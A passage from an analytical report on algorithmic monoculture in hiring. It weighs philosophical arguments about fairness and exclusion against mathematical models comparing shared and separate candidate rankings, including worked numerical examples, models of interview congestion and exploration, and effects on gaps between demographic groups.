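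This is a good answer to the claim that sharing a ranking creates unemployment. It is less effective against Creel's own claim about screening, because the number of applicants who get human consideration is not fixed as the number of jobs is. Ten recruiters can all read the same 400 applications. With the shared list, no human reads the applications of 600 of the 1,000 bookkeepers, while ten statistically independent decisions would leave out only about six people. Hedden and Raghavan say that their reply depends on each person taking only one job. They note that film awards are different because the Oscars, Cannes and the BAFTAs can all honour the same actor. Interviews resemble awards in this respect, so the remaining dispute is over how much an interview, or even a reading, is worth to someone who doesn't get the job.

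The point about runners-up also applies mainly to people near the top of the list. If ten firms fill 50 jobs from a shared top 400, the bookkeeper in 401st place will not move up far enough to matter. A fixed pass mark, such as the 0.5 at pymetrics, is harsher still, because an applicant's score doesn't improve when better candidates take jobs.

### A retreat to chances

A critic could accept that both systems leave the same number of people jobless but object to how they distribute chances. With a shared ranking, each person's chance of a job seems to be either 0 or 1, while with separate rankings most people have a chance in between.

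Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared ranking fixes each applicant's chance of a job at 0 or 1 while separate rankings allow chances in between. If each firm's algorithm and the order of hiring are settled, separate rankings also leave everyone with a chance of 0 or 1. Intermediate chances can arise if the order is left to chance. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them A, C, B. If Firm 1 goes first, A and C get the jobs, and if Firm 2 goes first, A and B do. But a shared system can also contain chance, as Creel's own remedy would. Even if the contrast held, someone would have to explain why intermediate chances are fairer.

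The best-known explanation comes from the philosopher John Broome. As Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*, he thinks fairness concerns claims, which are reasons to give a person some good that are also duties owed to her. Claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength, so equal claims should be satisfied equally. If two people have equal claims to one job, the perfectly fair result is that neither gets it, but that would waste the job, and other moral reasons usually outweigh fairness here. Tossing a coin is second best, because it gives both the same chance even though it can't give them the same result. Broome extends this to unequal claims, because he finds it implausible that a person with an only slightly weaker claim should have no chance.

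Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) propose a weighted lottery in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. They give each applicant's claim a strength between 0 and 1, and in each draw the applicant's chance is that number divided by the total for everyone still in the pool. If three people with claims of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 apply for one job, their chances are 60%, 30% and 10%. Always hiring the top scorer would violate Broome's conditions because the other two would have no chance. An equal lottery would also violate them because it ignores the differences in the strength of the applicants' claims.

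The procedure assumes that applicants have claims to jobs. Jain, Creel and Wilson say that need, desert and merit can all give applicants such claims once there is a vacancy. Creel and Hellman did not go this far, and they denied that applicants are entitled to a rational selection method. The two positions are compatible, because an employer can owe applicants proportional treatment without owing them efficiency. Still, a reader who agreed that the shoelace manager wrongs nobody may wonder where applicants' claims come from.

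Hedden and Raghavan make two replies to Broome. The first is that candidates differ in merit, and fairness might require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. They point out that Broome's only argument for giving weaker claims a chance is that he finds the alternative implausible, so the disagreement rests on opposing intuitions. But the view that the strongest claim should win does not justify an arbitrary ranking, since the two-column penalty puts some stronger bookkeepers below weaker ones.

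Their other reply grants Broome's theory but argues that, even if the ideal chances lie between 0 and 1, a system with only extreme chances may come closer to them than a system with intermediate ones. Suppose two people compete for one job and their fair chances are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving the job to the stronger candidate misses each fair chance by 0.1, while tossing a coin misses each by 0.4.

That disproves the general claim that intermediate chances are always fairer, but the example depends on a large gap between the candidates. If their fair chances are 0.6 and 0.4, choosing the stronger candidate outright misses by 0.4 and a coin toss by only 0.1. The two methods miss by the same amount at 0.75 and 0.25, so choosing outright is fairer only when one candidate's claim is more than three times as strong as the other's and the method picks the stronger candidate. If the ranking reverses the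 candidates in the 0.9 and 0.1 case, it misses by 0.9. The two-column penalty makes this kind of mistake, though seldom between candidates so far apart.

Close cases may also be common, at least as far as the data can show. Jain, Creel and Wilson cite a census dataset that researchers use to test income predictions. For 95% of the people in it, the recorded features match those of both high and low earners. Ranking such people strictly by score treats the software's guesses as more certain than they are.

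The reply to Broome defeats a general argument for separate rankings but doesn't justify an arbitrary shared one. An appeal to chances is also too weak to support the conclusion Creel wants. If all ten employers agreed to rank the applicants by a single fair lottery and keep the result for good, everybody would have an equal chance before the draw, but the same people would lose every time afterwards. Anyone who objects to this must care about how often the employers draw, as well as the odds in the first draw.

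### The same people every year

Hedden and Raghavan discuss this worry as the last version of the exclusion objection. In their simplified model, jobs last one year and then everybody applies again. If a shared ranking never changes, the same people are jobless every year. If firms use separate rankings that never change, who is jobless can still vary from year to year, because the firms may hire in a different order each time.

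In the example of the three candidates, a permanent shared ranking leaves C out of work every year with probability one third. With permanent separate rankings, C loses in 10 of the 36 pairs no matter which firm goes first, and in four other pairs her result depends on the order. Her risk of permanent exclusion therefore falls only from about 33% to about 28%. If the firms instead formed new random rankings each year, her risk of losing ten years in a row would be one third to the tenth power, or about 1 in 59,000, whether or not they shared a ranking. In a market this small, C is locked out mainly because the rankings never change, and sharing them adds little to her risk.

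Hedden and Raghavan think that any decent algorithm will change its rankings as people gain credentials or perform better at work. A shared ranking may respond to such changes more reliably, since a change in who is at the bottom always changes who is jobless. With separate rankings, the same person can stay jobless even when the rankings change. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, and B is jobless. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is jobless again. They add that separate rankings may together draw on more information, and that a better-informed system could reach the same results more consistently from year to year.

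Whether changing rankings help the excluded depends on what changes them, though. Only people with jobs can improve their recent job performance, while those who were rejected last year have a gap in their CVs. Benjamin Eidelson's term "patterned inequality" covers such cases, which Jain, Creel and Wilson describe as ones where getting one opportunity makes a person more likely to get the next. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain and colleagues note that a single firm may see nothing troubling in software that rejects people with employment gaps. But every firm might use such software, and the gap may come from illness or childcare. Firms with separate software would produce the same pattern if they all penalized gaps, so this feedback counts against agreement among employers, whatever causes it.

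Hedden and Raghavan observe that if need contributes to a person's claim to a job, the same people would not always have the strongest claims, because someone who had a job last year usually needs one less this year. That is true of an ideal scheme that takes need into account, but hiring software generally tries to predict performance, and an applicant doesn't rise in the ranking because she has been out of work for five years. If need does contribute, her claim grows while her rank stays the same or falls, which supports the critics.

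### If jobs are fixed and the same people lose

Suppose Hedden and Raghavan are right about the number of jobs, but a shared ranking makes the same people lose every year. If 100 bookkeepers compete for 90 jobs over ten years and the same ten people always lose, each of them goes ten years without work. If the losses rotate evenly instead, each of the 100 bookkeepers is out of work for one year. Both cases add up to 100 years of unemployment, so counting jobs does not distinguish them.

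To prefer rotation, someone who cares only about total harm must also assume that a tenth year without work does more damage than a first. Research on savings, health and discouragement makes this plausible. A contractualist doesn't need this assumption, because she compares people's objections one by one, and a person who has been out of work for ten years has a much stronger objection than anyone who has lost a single year. Rotation also meets Creel's condition that the alternative must not simply move the exclusion to other people, since nobody loses ten years.

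This part of the moral argument holds even if the number of jobs is fixed, and Hedden and Raghavan don't argue against it directly. They question the factual premise that sharing a ranking makes the same people lose more persistently than separate rankings would. Creel needs that premise, at least if she is objecting to shared ranking in particular, and she also needs randomising to spread the losses without serious drawbacks. To defend shared ranking in general, Hedden and Raghavan would have to show that hiring fills a roughly fixed number of jobs and that a place in the screening is worth little to someone who doesn't get a job. They would also have to show either that rankings change in ways the jobless can benefit from, or that separate rankings would exclude the same people anyway.

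The strength of the objection also depends on why the ten people rank last. If they are the weakest bookkeepers, accurate separate rankings would tend to exclude them too, and employers would lose something by giving them a turn. That gives employers a justification, but whether it is sufficient depends on the claim about exclusion that Creel and Hellman do not fully defend. If the ten rank last because of a page layout, employers could hire them in turn with equally good applicants and lose nothing, so they have no justification for always rejecting them.

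It is harder to say whom the ten could blame. Each employer does only what the shoelace manager did, and none of them can see what the others have decided. Creel's contractualist argument applies to the system as a whole, which suggests that the ten have a complaint against those who can change it. A vendor that sells one ranking to ten firms could vary the results it gives them. Jain and colleagues want regulators to collect results from many firms and look for people whom every firm rejects. Creel and Hellman would also encourage laws to stop one company's algorithms from dominating a sector, though they warn that rival algorithms trained on similar data might still reject the same people.

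## What mathematical models say about who gets hired

If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared ranking can change only who gets them. When ten employers each have their own view, a weak applicant may find one who likes her, and a strong applicant may meet several who don't. When all ten use the same ranking, everyone above a certain score is in demand and everyone below it is out of work. In models of hiring, this shared ranking separates applicants perfectly by score but usually separates them less sharply by ability than independent judgments do.

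In most of these models, the two-column penalty would be one of many random errors in a score. Such errors raise some people's scores and lower others' for reasons unrelated to their work and, by assumption, aren't concentrated in any particular group.

### Ten employers and 500 jobs

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) compares shared and separate rankings most directly. As in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, each applicant has one true value, v, and employers see only an estimate, v + X. The random error X is the same at every employer under a shared ranking and is drawn independently for each employer under separate rankings. Every employer has the same number of jobs, there are fewer jobs than applicants, and applicants differ at random in which employer they like best.

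Every employer makes an offer to everyone whose estimate exceeds its cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. The cutoffs are market-clearing, which means that these choices exactly fill the jobs. Since the employers are alike, they all have the same cutoff, and one comparison settles whether an applicant gets a job:

- shared ranking: v + X > cutoff
- separate rankings: v + the highest of the applicant's errors > cutoff

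The following example, created for this report, applies these two formulas to 1,000 applicants and ten employers with 50 jobs each. True values and errors both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

With a shared ranking, the cutoff is 0, because half of all estimates lie above it. An applicant one standard deviation above average gets a job unless her error is below −1, so her chance is 0.84. An applicant one standard deviation below average needs an error above 1, so his chance is 0.16.

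With separate rankings, too many applicants would clear a cutoff of 0, because each has ten chances. The cutoff has to be about 1.53 for only half of them to clear it at least once. The stronger applicant then needs at least one of her ten errors to exceed 0.53. Each error falls short with probability 0.70, so all ten do with probability 0.70 to the tenth power, or about 0.03, and her chance of a job is 0.97. The weaker applicant needs an error above 2.53, and his chance of getting at least one in ten draws is 0.06.

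| True value | Shared ranking, cutoff 0 | Separate rankings, cutoff 1.53 | Separate rankings, cutoff left at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| +0.5 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| −1 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.82 |
| All applicants | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

Ten employers who rank applicants separately therefore select strong applicants more reliably than ten who share a ranking, even though each employer's judgment is equally inaccurate. The average true value of the people hired is 0.69 with separate rankings and 0.56 with a shared one. It would be 0.80 if employers could see true values.

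The last column shows how many extra jobs a fixed cutoff would require. If employers kept the cutoff at 0 when they stopped sharing a ranking, an applicant well below average would pass somewhere with probability 0.82, but so would 91% of all applicants. Employers would need 909 jobs and have only 500. A person fails everywhere only if her shortfall, −v, is larger than all ten errors. The shortfall and the errors are eleven independent draws from the same distribution, each equally likely to be the largest, so one person in eleven fails everywhere. The column does fit a first screening with a fixed pass mark.

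### Only the highest score counts

Peng and Garg proved that when employers rank applicants separately, as the number of employers grows, the chance of getting a job approaches 1 for everyone who would get one if rankings had no errors, and 0 for everyone else. This holds however large the typical error is, provided that extreme errors are rare enough, as they are in a normal distribution. With a shared ranking, adding employers does not make selection more accurate. Many employers using separate, inaccurate rankings can therefore select better applicants than they would by sharing a single, more accurate ranking, even if they never exchange information.

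This happens because the highest of many errors is fairly predictable. A single error drawn from a standard normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 with a standard deviation of 0.59, and the highest of 100 averages 2.51 with a standard deviation of 0.43. When every applicant's highest error is about the same size, it gives no one an advantage, and who clears the cutoff depends on their true value. Peng and Garg compare this to ranking students by their best score across many tests. If Bob, the weaker student, has a 25% chance of beating Alice on any one test, his chance of having the higher best score shrinks towards zero as the number of tests grows.

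Under these conditions, an arbitrary penalty at one employer does little harm to a good applicant, because she can still score high at another. When employers share a ranking, she has only one score, so the penalty affects her at all of them.

Successful applicants, however, do better with a shared ranking, because anyone who clears the cutoff gets offers from every employer and can take the job she likes best. In the example, each employer sharing the list makes offers to 500 people to fill 50 jobs. An employer with its own ranking makes offers to about 140, and only about 140 of the 500 people who get jobs receive an offer from their favourite employer. An applicant one standard deviation above average has a 0.84 chance of getting her first choice with a shared ranking and a 0.30 chance with separate ones, but her chance of getting any job is 0.84 with a shared ranking and 0.97 with separate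 ones. Which system she should prefer depends on how much she wants to avoid getting no job. Peng and Garg compare this to school admissions, where a single lottery number for all schools gets more pupils into their first choice than a separate lottery at each school.

The claim that everyone who is hired gets their first choice depends on applicants having different favourites. If they all want the same employer, few can get it under either system. Peng and Garg ran simulations with ten employers of 50 jobs each and made applicants' preferences more and more alike. Applicants who got jobs still liked them better on average under a shared ranking, and employers still hired better people under separate rankings.

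In this model, sending more applications improves an applicant's chances only if employers rank candidates separately, because each application then gets a new score. With a shared ranking, every application gets the same score, so someone who applies only to her favourite employer does as well as someone who applies to all ten. In the ten-employer example with separate rankings, an applicant with a true value of 1 has a 0.97 chance of a job if she sends ten applications like everyone else, but 0.65 if she sends only three. An applicant with a true value of 0.5 who sends all ten then has a better chance than she does, at 0.81.

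This result weakens the case for separate rankings where applying takes money or time. Peng and Garg cite figures from the Common Application, a form that many American colleges accept. Students who used it for 15 or more applications in 2021–22 were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. But the result also means that applicants whom a shared ranking underrates can't improve their chances by submitting more applications.

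### When more employers make hiring random

How well separate rankings perform depends on how often employers make enormous mistakes. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, proved that separate rankings perform badly if errors have a long tail. Errors have a long tail if, for any fixed amount d, the probability that an error larger than x is also larger than x + d approaches 1 as x grows. In that case, every applicant's chance of a job approaches the ratio of jobs to applicants as the number of employers grows. With 500 jobs for 1,000 people, strong and weak applicants would both have a chance approaching one half.

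The proof depends on what an advantage in true value is worth when the cutoff is very high, as it must be when applicants have many chances to clear it. Compare two people whose true values are 1 and 0:

- With normal errors, the better applicant is about 17 times as likely to clear a cutoff of 3 at a given employer, and about 110 times as likely to clear a cutoff of 5.
- With exponential errors, she is always about 2.7 times as likely, however high the cutoff.
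- With a long-tailed distribution in which the chance of an error above x is 1/x², she is 1.23 times as likely to clear a cutoff of 10 and only 1.02 times as likely to clear a cutoff of 100.

When errors are long-tailed, an employer occasionally takes a hopeless applicant for a genius. The people who get offers are then those whom some employer has wildly overrated, which can happen to nearly anyone. Peng and Garg simulated 2,000 applicants and 1,000 places. As they added selectors, short-tailed errors led to a sharp cutoff in quality between those who got in and those who didn't, while long-tailed errors gave applicants about the same chance whatever their quality. With exponential errors, adding selectors made little difference.

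A shared ranking with the same long-tailed errors does not get worse as the number of employers grows, so it can select better people than separate rankings do. Both papers are theoretical and do not establish which kind of error real employers make. The 2024 paper relaxes some of the earlier assumptions by allowing applicants to have any preferences and employers to differ in size, as long as none is disproportionately large.

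### Errors that employers share

Both papers also assume that separate employers make independent errors, which Hedden and Raghavan call implausible. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive applicants and underrate those with foreign accents, and algorithms from different vendors often learn from overlapping data. The more similar employers' errors are, the less employers gain by judging separately.

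Suppose that in the ten-employer example, half the variance of each employer's error comes from a source common to all ten, such as a misleading CV, and half is specific to that employer. The strong applicant's chance of a job is then 0.89 and the weak applicant's is 0.11. These figures are closer to those for a shared ranking (0.84 and 0.16) than to those for fully independent rankings (0.97 and 0.06). Adding employers can cancel their individual errors but not the common one, so even with an unlimited number of employers, the strong applicant's chance would reach only about 0.92.

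If all ten employers independently dislike two-column CVs, their rankings will share that bias, and buying the rankings from ten different vendors will not remove it. Separate rankings protect applicants only from arbitrary biases that differ between employers.

### A more accurate ranking and worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that employers may all adopt a shared ranking even when it gives them worse staff. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its list. Each firm can use its own private ranking or a more accurate one available to both. Under certain conditions, the shared ranking is the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, yet the two would hire better people if both used their private rankings.

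A small example, again the present author's own, shows how this can happen. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. The rankings follow the Mallows model, which divides a ranking's probability by a fixed number for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. That number is 2 for the private rankings and 2.2 for the shared one, so each private ranking is entirely correct 38% of the time and the shared one 41%. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

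| | Other firm uses its private ranking | Other firm uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its private ranking | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 1.282 | 1.239 |

In both columns the firm does better with the shared ranking, so both adopt it and get 1.239 each. If neither had adopted it, each would have got 1.241. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare such cases to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everybody's journey slower because all drivers choose it.

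Independent rankings help the firm that hires second. If a shared ranking wrongly puts the worst candidate second, that firm will hire him, whereas a new ranking gives it another chance to catch the mistake. Even when all the rankings have the same accuracy as the private ones, a level of 2, the firms hire the two best candidates 60% of the time if they use separate rankings and 57% of the time if they share one.

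The general proof requires two conditions. One is that when two equally accurate private rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second choice. The firm that hires second therefore prefers a fresh ranking to an equally accurate copy of its rival's. The other condition is that the firm hiring second does better if its rival has used a less accurate ranking.

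A firm whose rival uses the shared ranking prefers to rank candidates itself when the shared ranking is only as accurate as a private one, and prefers to use the shared ranking when it is nearly perfect. At some accuracy in between, the firm does equally well either way. Both firms would then be better off without the shared ranking, because a firm that ranks privately does better when its rival also ranks privately and is therefore weaker competition. If the shared ranking is slightly more accurate than this, both firms strictly prefer to use it, yet both still do worse than if neither had used it.

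Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the Mallows model always meets the two conditions, regardless of the candidates' values. For scores with normal errors, they proved it only for three candidates. With another common distribution, the Laplace, they found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival. With Gumbel errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference. The losses they calculated are small: about 4% in an example with normal errors, and an average of 0.551 instead of 0.552 in one with three firms. These results refute the idea that a more accurate algorithm must improve hiring overall, but they don't suggest employers are losing much.

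### How much free choice can cost

Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025) asked how large such losses can get in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. (Jon Kleinberg wrote the 2021 paper with Raghavan.) Their model allows any number of firms and any number of rankings, some shared and some private. The price of anarchy is the total value of hires under the best possible assignment of rankings to firms, divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no firm can gain by switching rankings on its own. They proved that the price of anarchy is at most 2, so when firms choose their own rankings, the hires in any equilibrium are worth at least half the best possible total.

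The proof compares an equilibrium with the best assignment, firm by firm. When a firm's turn comes in the equilibrium, either an earlier firm has already hired the person it would hire under the best assignment, or that person is still available. If the people already hired account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium reaches at least half because it includes them. Otherwise, the people still available account for more than half. Each firm could then switch to the ranking it has in the best assignment and expect to do at least as well as hiring the available person. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms together must already be getting more than half of the best total.

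An extreme case comes close to the limit. Suppose two candidates are valuable, one slightly more than the other, and a huge number of others have no value to any firm. One shared ranking always puts the best candidate first and orders everyone else at random. Another always puts both valuable candidates near the top. If every firm uses the first ranking, one firm hires the best candidate and the rest almost certainly hire people of no value to them. If every firm used the second, they would hire both valuable candidates and nearly double the total value of their hires, but no firm gains by switching alone.

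Hedden and Raghavan use this bound to argue that Peng and Garg's results have limited force. Firms in Peng and Garg's model cannot choose whether to share a ranking, but real firms that could gain from independent information have a reason to seek it. This is a fair point about employers, but it is less reassuring for applicants. If the two-column penalty replaces one good bookkeeper with an equally good one, the total value of hires stays the same, so no measure based on that total will show the loss to the rejected applicant.

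The bound also requires each ranking to be "stochastically consistent", which roughly means that, given where everyone else stands, it is at least as likely to put the better of two candidates above the worse as the other way round. Rankings with normally distributed errors meet this condition. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if a ranking can favour the worse candidate to a limited degree δ, between 0 and 1, the bound becomes 1 + 1/(1 − δ)², which is about 2.2 when δ is 0.1 and 5 when δ is 0.5. Software that always puts a good bookkeeper with a two-column CV below a worse one with a single-column CV has a δ of 1, for which the formula gives no bound. If rankings can break the condition in any way, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

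### Crowding around the same people

In all the models so far, firms fill their jobs. Real employers have to interview people first, and if they share a ranking, they may all interview the same people. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) models this congestion. All firms see the same score for each applicant, the probability of passing an interview. Each firm can interview only a limited share of applicants and makes an offer to everyone who passes. Applicants with several offers pick one at random, and the firms they turn down do not get another round.

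In one modeled case, two firms can each interview 20% of applicants, and applicants' scores, which represent their chances of passing an interview, are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If both firms interview the top 20%, whose average score is 0.9, and an applicant who passes one interview also passes the other, then 18% of all applicants get a job. If the firms divide the top 40% between them, 32% get a job. Among 1,000 applicants, 140 fewer people would get a job when both firms interview the same people, and 800 would get no interview instead of 600.

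Each firm benefits from dividing up the applicants. An interview with someone the other firm is also interviewing yields at most half a hire on average, while everyone in the top 40% has at least a 0.6 chance of passing. If each firm could interview 35% of applicants, some overlap would be worthwhile. In one equilibrium, both firms interview people with scores above about 0.87, and only one interviews each person between 0.43 and 0.87. A firm may also interview the best applicants, skip the next group and interview others with lower scores.

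Baek and colleagues found that the gain from such strategic behaviour is greatest when firms can interview very few people. As interview capacity shrinks towards zero, the number of hires made by N strategic firms approaches N times the number made by N firms that all pick the top scorers. In every case they calculated, a central planner would have increased hires by less than 15% beyond what strategic firms achieved.

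However, a firm can avoid applicants whom many other firms are pursuing only if it knows who they are. Baek and colleagues found that a firm may need hundreds of observations from its own records to tell which of two groups of applicants is the better choice, so they want hiring platforms to show employers how many others are interviewing each person. Without such information, a shared ranking could leave jobs empty and more people out of work. This is an exception to the rule that the number of hires is fixed, and how long the jobs stay empty depends on whether firms can return to the list when their offers fail. The model does not compare shared with separate rankings, so it gives no estimate of how many more jobs separate rankings would fill.

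A more accurate ranking can make crowding worse even when only one firm is choosing. *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) models a firm that has a noisy ranking and also knows which candidates already have a job. Employed candidates are more likely to be good but less likely to accept an offer. Under some conditions, a more accurate ranking makes the firm more likely to pursue someone who is already employed, although an unemployed candidate may need the interview more.

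### Combining the rankings into one

Separate rankings select well in these models because ten employers have ten times as much information as one. A vendor could in principle combine all this information into a single ranking, which computer scientists call an ensemble. Hedden and Raghavan compared an ordinary shared ranking, separate rankings, and a shared ranking based on the average of all the firms' separate estimates. They simulated 1,000 candidates whose true values followed the standard normal distribution, with estimation errors that had a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaged over 1,000 runs, firms hired the best people with the ensemble, however many firms there were. Separate rankings did almost as well, and the ordinary shared ranking did worse than both. The order was the same whether firms hired one after another or all at once.

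Averaging employers' estimates of an applicant uses all of them, while under separate hiring only the highest determines whether the applicant gets a job. In the ten-employer example, averaging ten independent errors reduces the standard deviation of the error from 1 to about 0.32. The applicant one standard deviation above average would then get a job with probability above 0.999, compared with 0.97 when employers rank applicants separately.

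An ensemble would also shrink an arbitrary penalty to a tenth of its size if only one of the ten employers applied it, but it would not shrink a penalty that all ten applied. Since all ten would use the same list, any remaining errors would affect an applicant at every employer.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that ensembles are practical. Someone would have to collect every hiring manager's opinion of every applicant, which could defeat the purpose of using an algorithm. Vendors would also have to combine different kinds of evidence. For example, one firm might use a personality test and another an applicant's social media posts, and a central vendor may not find it worthwhile to collect both. The simulations show that firms can share a ranking without lowering the quality of hires, but an ordinary vendor's product does not combine the judgments its clients would have made on their own.

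### Whether anyone discovers the mistake

An employer who never hires people with two-column CVs never learns how well they would have done. Hedden and Raghavan consider this failure to explore perhaps the most compelling objection to shared rankings. They study it as a bandit problem, in which people repeatedly choose between options whose average payoffs they don't know, and see only the payoff of the option they chose. People who always choose what has looked best so far may abandon the better option for good after a few unlucky results.

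In their theorem, people choose between two options, and everyone starts with the same small sample of results from each. Either everyone sees all earlier choices and payoffs, or people are split into several groups and see only those from their own group. At the end, an observer pools all the results and picks the option with the higher average. If the process runs long enough, the observer is more likely to pick the wrong option when everyone shared information.

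Suppose that, given the starting sample, a single group has a 20% chance of settling permanently on the worse option. If all the groups share information, they are in effect one group, and the observer is wrong about 20% of the time. If five groups learn separately, she is wrong only when all five settle on the worse option, which has a probability of 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. When the groups disagree, she has plenty of results from both options and can tell which is better.

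Hiring differs from this set-up because two firms can't employ the same person. Even with a shared ranking, most firms have to try people who weren't their first choice. Hedden and Raghavan therefore ran a second set of simulations, with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. After each round, all firms learned how every employee had performed. Separate rankings still led to better hires over time than a shared one and left fewer mistakes about who the best candidates were. An ensemble led to better hires than either and left about as few mistakes as separate rankings.

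Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that it is generous to assume firms see how each other's employees perform. They also note that real platforms do some exploring. LinkedIn, for example, sometimes shows results it does not expect to be the best. But firms that go further down a list still learn nothing about people ranked too low for any firm to reach. If an arbitrary penalty ranks someone that low, only deliberate exploration or a different ranking will produce evidence that the penalty was a mistake.

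### If there is no single best candidate

Nearly all comparisons of hiring quality assume that employers would rank applicants identically if they made no errors. Some other results don't need this assumption. As long as all jobs get filled, the same number of people are hired under shared and separate rankings, whatever employers want and however their errors are related. Extra applications are useless with a shared ranking because every employer uses the same score, whether or not it measures anything. But three claims require both a true ordering of applicants and errors that are at least partly independent: that separate rankings pick out the best people, that a more accurate shared ranking can lower the quality of hires, and that an ensemble does best.

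Peng and Garg partly relaxed the assumption of a single ordering in 2024. Their results also hold for a large group of employers who agree about applicants' true value, even when other employers in the market want something different. In that case, the results concern who can get an offer from some employer in the group, since applicants may prefer to work elsewhere.

If employers' needs really differ, X in the ten-employer example can be treated as a measure of how well an applicant suits a particular employer, rather than as an error. With separate rankings, the same people get the same jobs as before, but the applicant with a true value of −1 who clears one employer's cutoff is now the right person for that job, and every hire is worth at least 1.53 to the employer who makes it. A shared ranking that measured general ability perfectly would produce hires worth 0.80 on average. Averaging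 the ten employers' scores into an ensemble would raise this only to 0.84, because the average removes most of what makes a person suitable for one particular employer. A vendor could avoid that loss by calculating a different score for each client, but the clients would then no longer share a ranking.

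## How differences between employers change gaps between groups

A criterion that has nothing to do with race or sex can still disadvantage one group more than another, as the two-column penalty did when more women than men used that layout. If ten employers each had a different quirk, some would accidentally be biased against women and others against men. Peng and Garg leave open what happens in their models when some firms are biased towards one group. The effect on the gap between groups depends largely on whether the employers' biases are against the same group.

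### Biases that cancel out

In an example made up for this report, 200 equally able candidates, 100 in group A and 100 in group B, apply to ten employers with ten jobs each. Each employer is so biased that it ranks everyone in one group above everyone in the other. The results follow by counting.

| Employers that put group A first | Hired from group A | Hired from group B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0 |
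| 9 | 90 | 10 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 |

The first row describes ten employers whose lists all favour group A, whether they share one list or each use a different one. Separate rankings help group B only if some of them favour group B.

Even then, separate rankings don't change the average number of jobs a group gets. Suppose nine of the ten employers favour group A, and a vendor builds the shared list by copying one employer at random. Group A then gets all 100 jobs with probability 0.9 and none with probability 0.1. That averages 90, the same number it gets when the employers rank separately. If five employers favour each group, the average is 50 either way, but the shared list always gives one group all the jobs, while separate rankings guarantee each group 50.

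The five-and-five market has no overall hiring gap, but it is completely segregated. Each employer hires 10% of one group and nobody from the other, so each has an impact ratio of zero, the worst possible. The segregation matters less if the jobs are similar. If the five employers that prefer group A also pay more, group A's hires earn more on average, even though both groups get the same number of jobs.

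### A bias that every employer has

Now suppose every employer has a mild bias. In the model with ten employers, 1,000 applicants and 500 jobs, the applicants are split evenly between two equally able groups, and every employer subtracts 0.5, or half a standard deviation of true ability, from the scores of group B. The cutoffs adjust so that employers still fill all 500 jobs. These calculations are again the present author's own.

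Average applicants from groups A and B differ in their chance of getting a job by 0.20 with a shared ranking and by 0.33 with separate rankings. With a shared ranking, the cutoff falls from 0 to −0.25. The applicant from group A gets a job if her one error is above −0.25, and her chance is 0.60. The applicant from group B needs an error above 0.25, and his chance is 0.40. With separate rankings, the cutoff is about 1.28. The applicant from group A needs at least one of her ten errors to exceed 1.28, and her chance is 0.65. The applicant from group B needs at least one of his ten to exceed 1.78, and his chance is 0.32.

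| True value | Shared: A | Shared: B | Gap | Separate: A | Separate: B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| −1 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Luck matters less when only the best of an applicant's ten errors counts, so the penalty decides more of the close cases and the gap grows for average applicants. The accuracy of separate rankings becomes a disadvantage when every employer measures the same wrong thing. With an unlimited number of employers, every applicant whose true value is within 0.25 of the average would get a job if she were in group A but not if she were in group B.

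Separate rankings make the gap smaller for strong and weak applicants, who are further from the cutoff, so the effect on the whole group is modest. With a shared ranking, 285 of the 500 people in group A and 215 of those in group B get jobs. With separate rankings, the numbers are about 293 and 207, so group B gets about eight fewer jobs. With very many employers, the numbers would approach 300 and 200.

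A penalty does less damage when only some employers apply it. If ten employers rank applicants separately and one applies the penalty, the gap between average applicants is about 0.03. If about six apply it, the gap reaches 0.20, the same as under a shared ranking that contains the penalty. Separate rankings can therefore produce a larger gap than a shared ranking when most employers apply the penalty.

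### Becker's marginal employer

Economists have studied a version of this question since 1957, when Gary Becker published *The Economics of Discrimination*. Becker asked how Black workers' wages depend on differences in prejudice among employers. *Prejudice and The Economics of Discrimination* (Charles and Guryan, 2007) describes his model. In the model, Black and white workers are equally productive, but a prejudiced employer acts as if each Black worker cost an amount d on top of the wage. The employer hires white workers if their wage is lower than the Black wage plus d, and Black workers if it is higher. The least prejudiced employers therefore hire the Black workers, and the most prejudiced hire only white workers.

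In between is an employer who finds both equally attractive, and at his firm

white wage = Black wage + d

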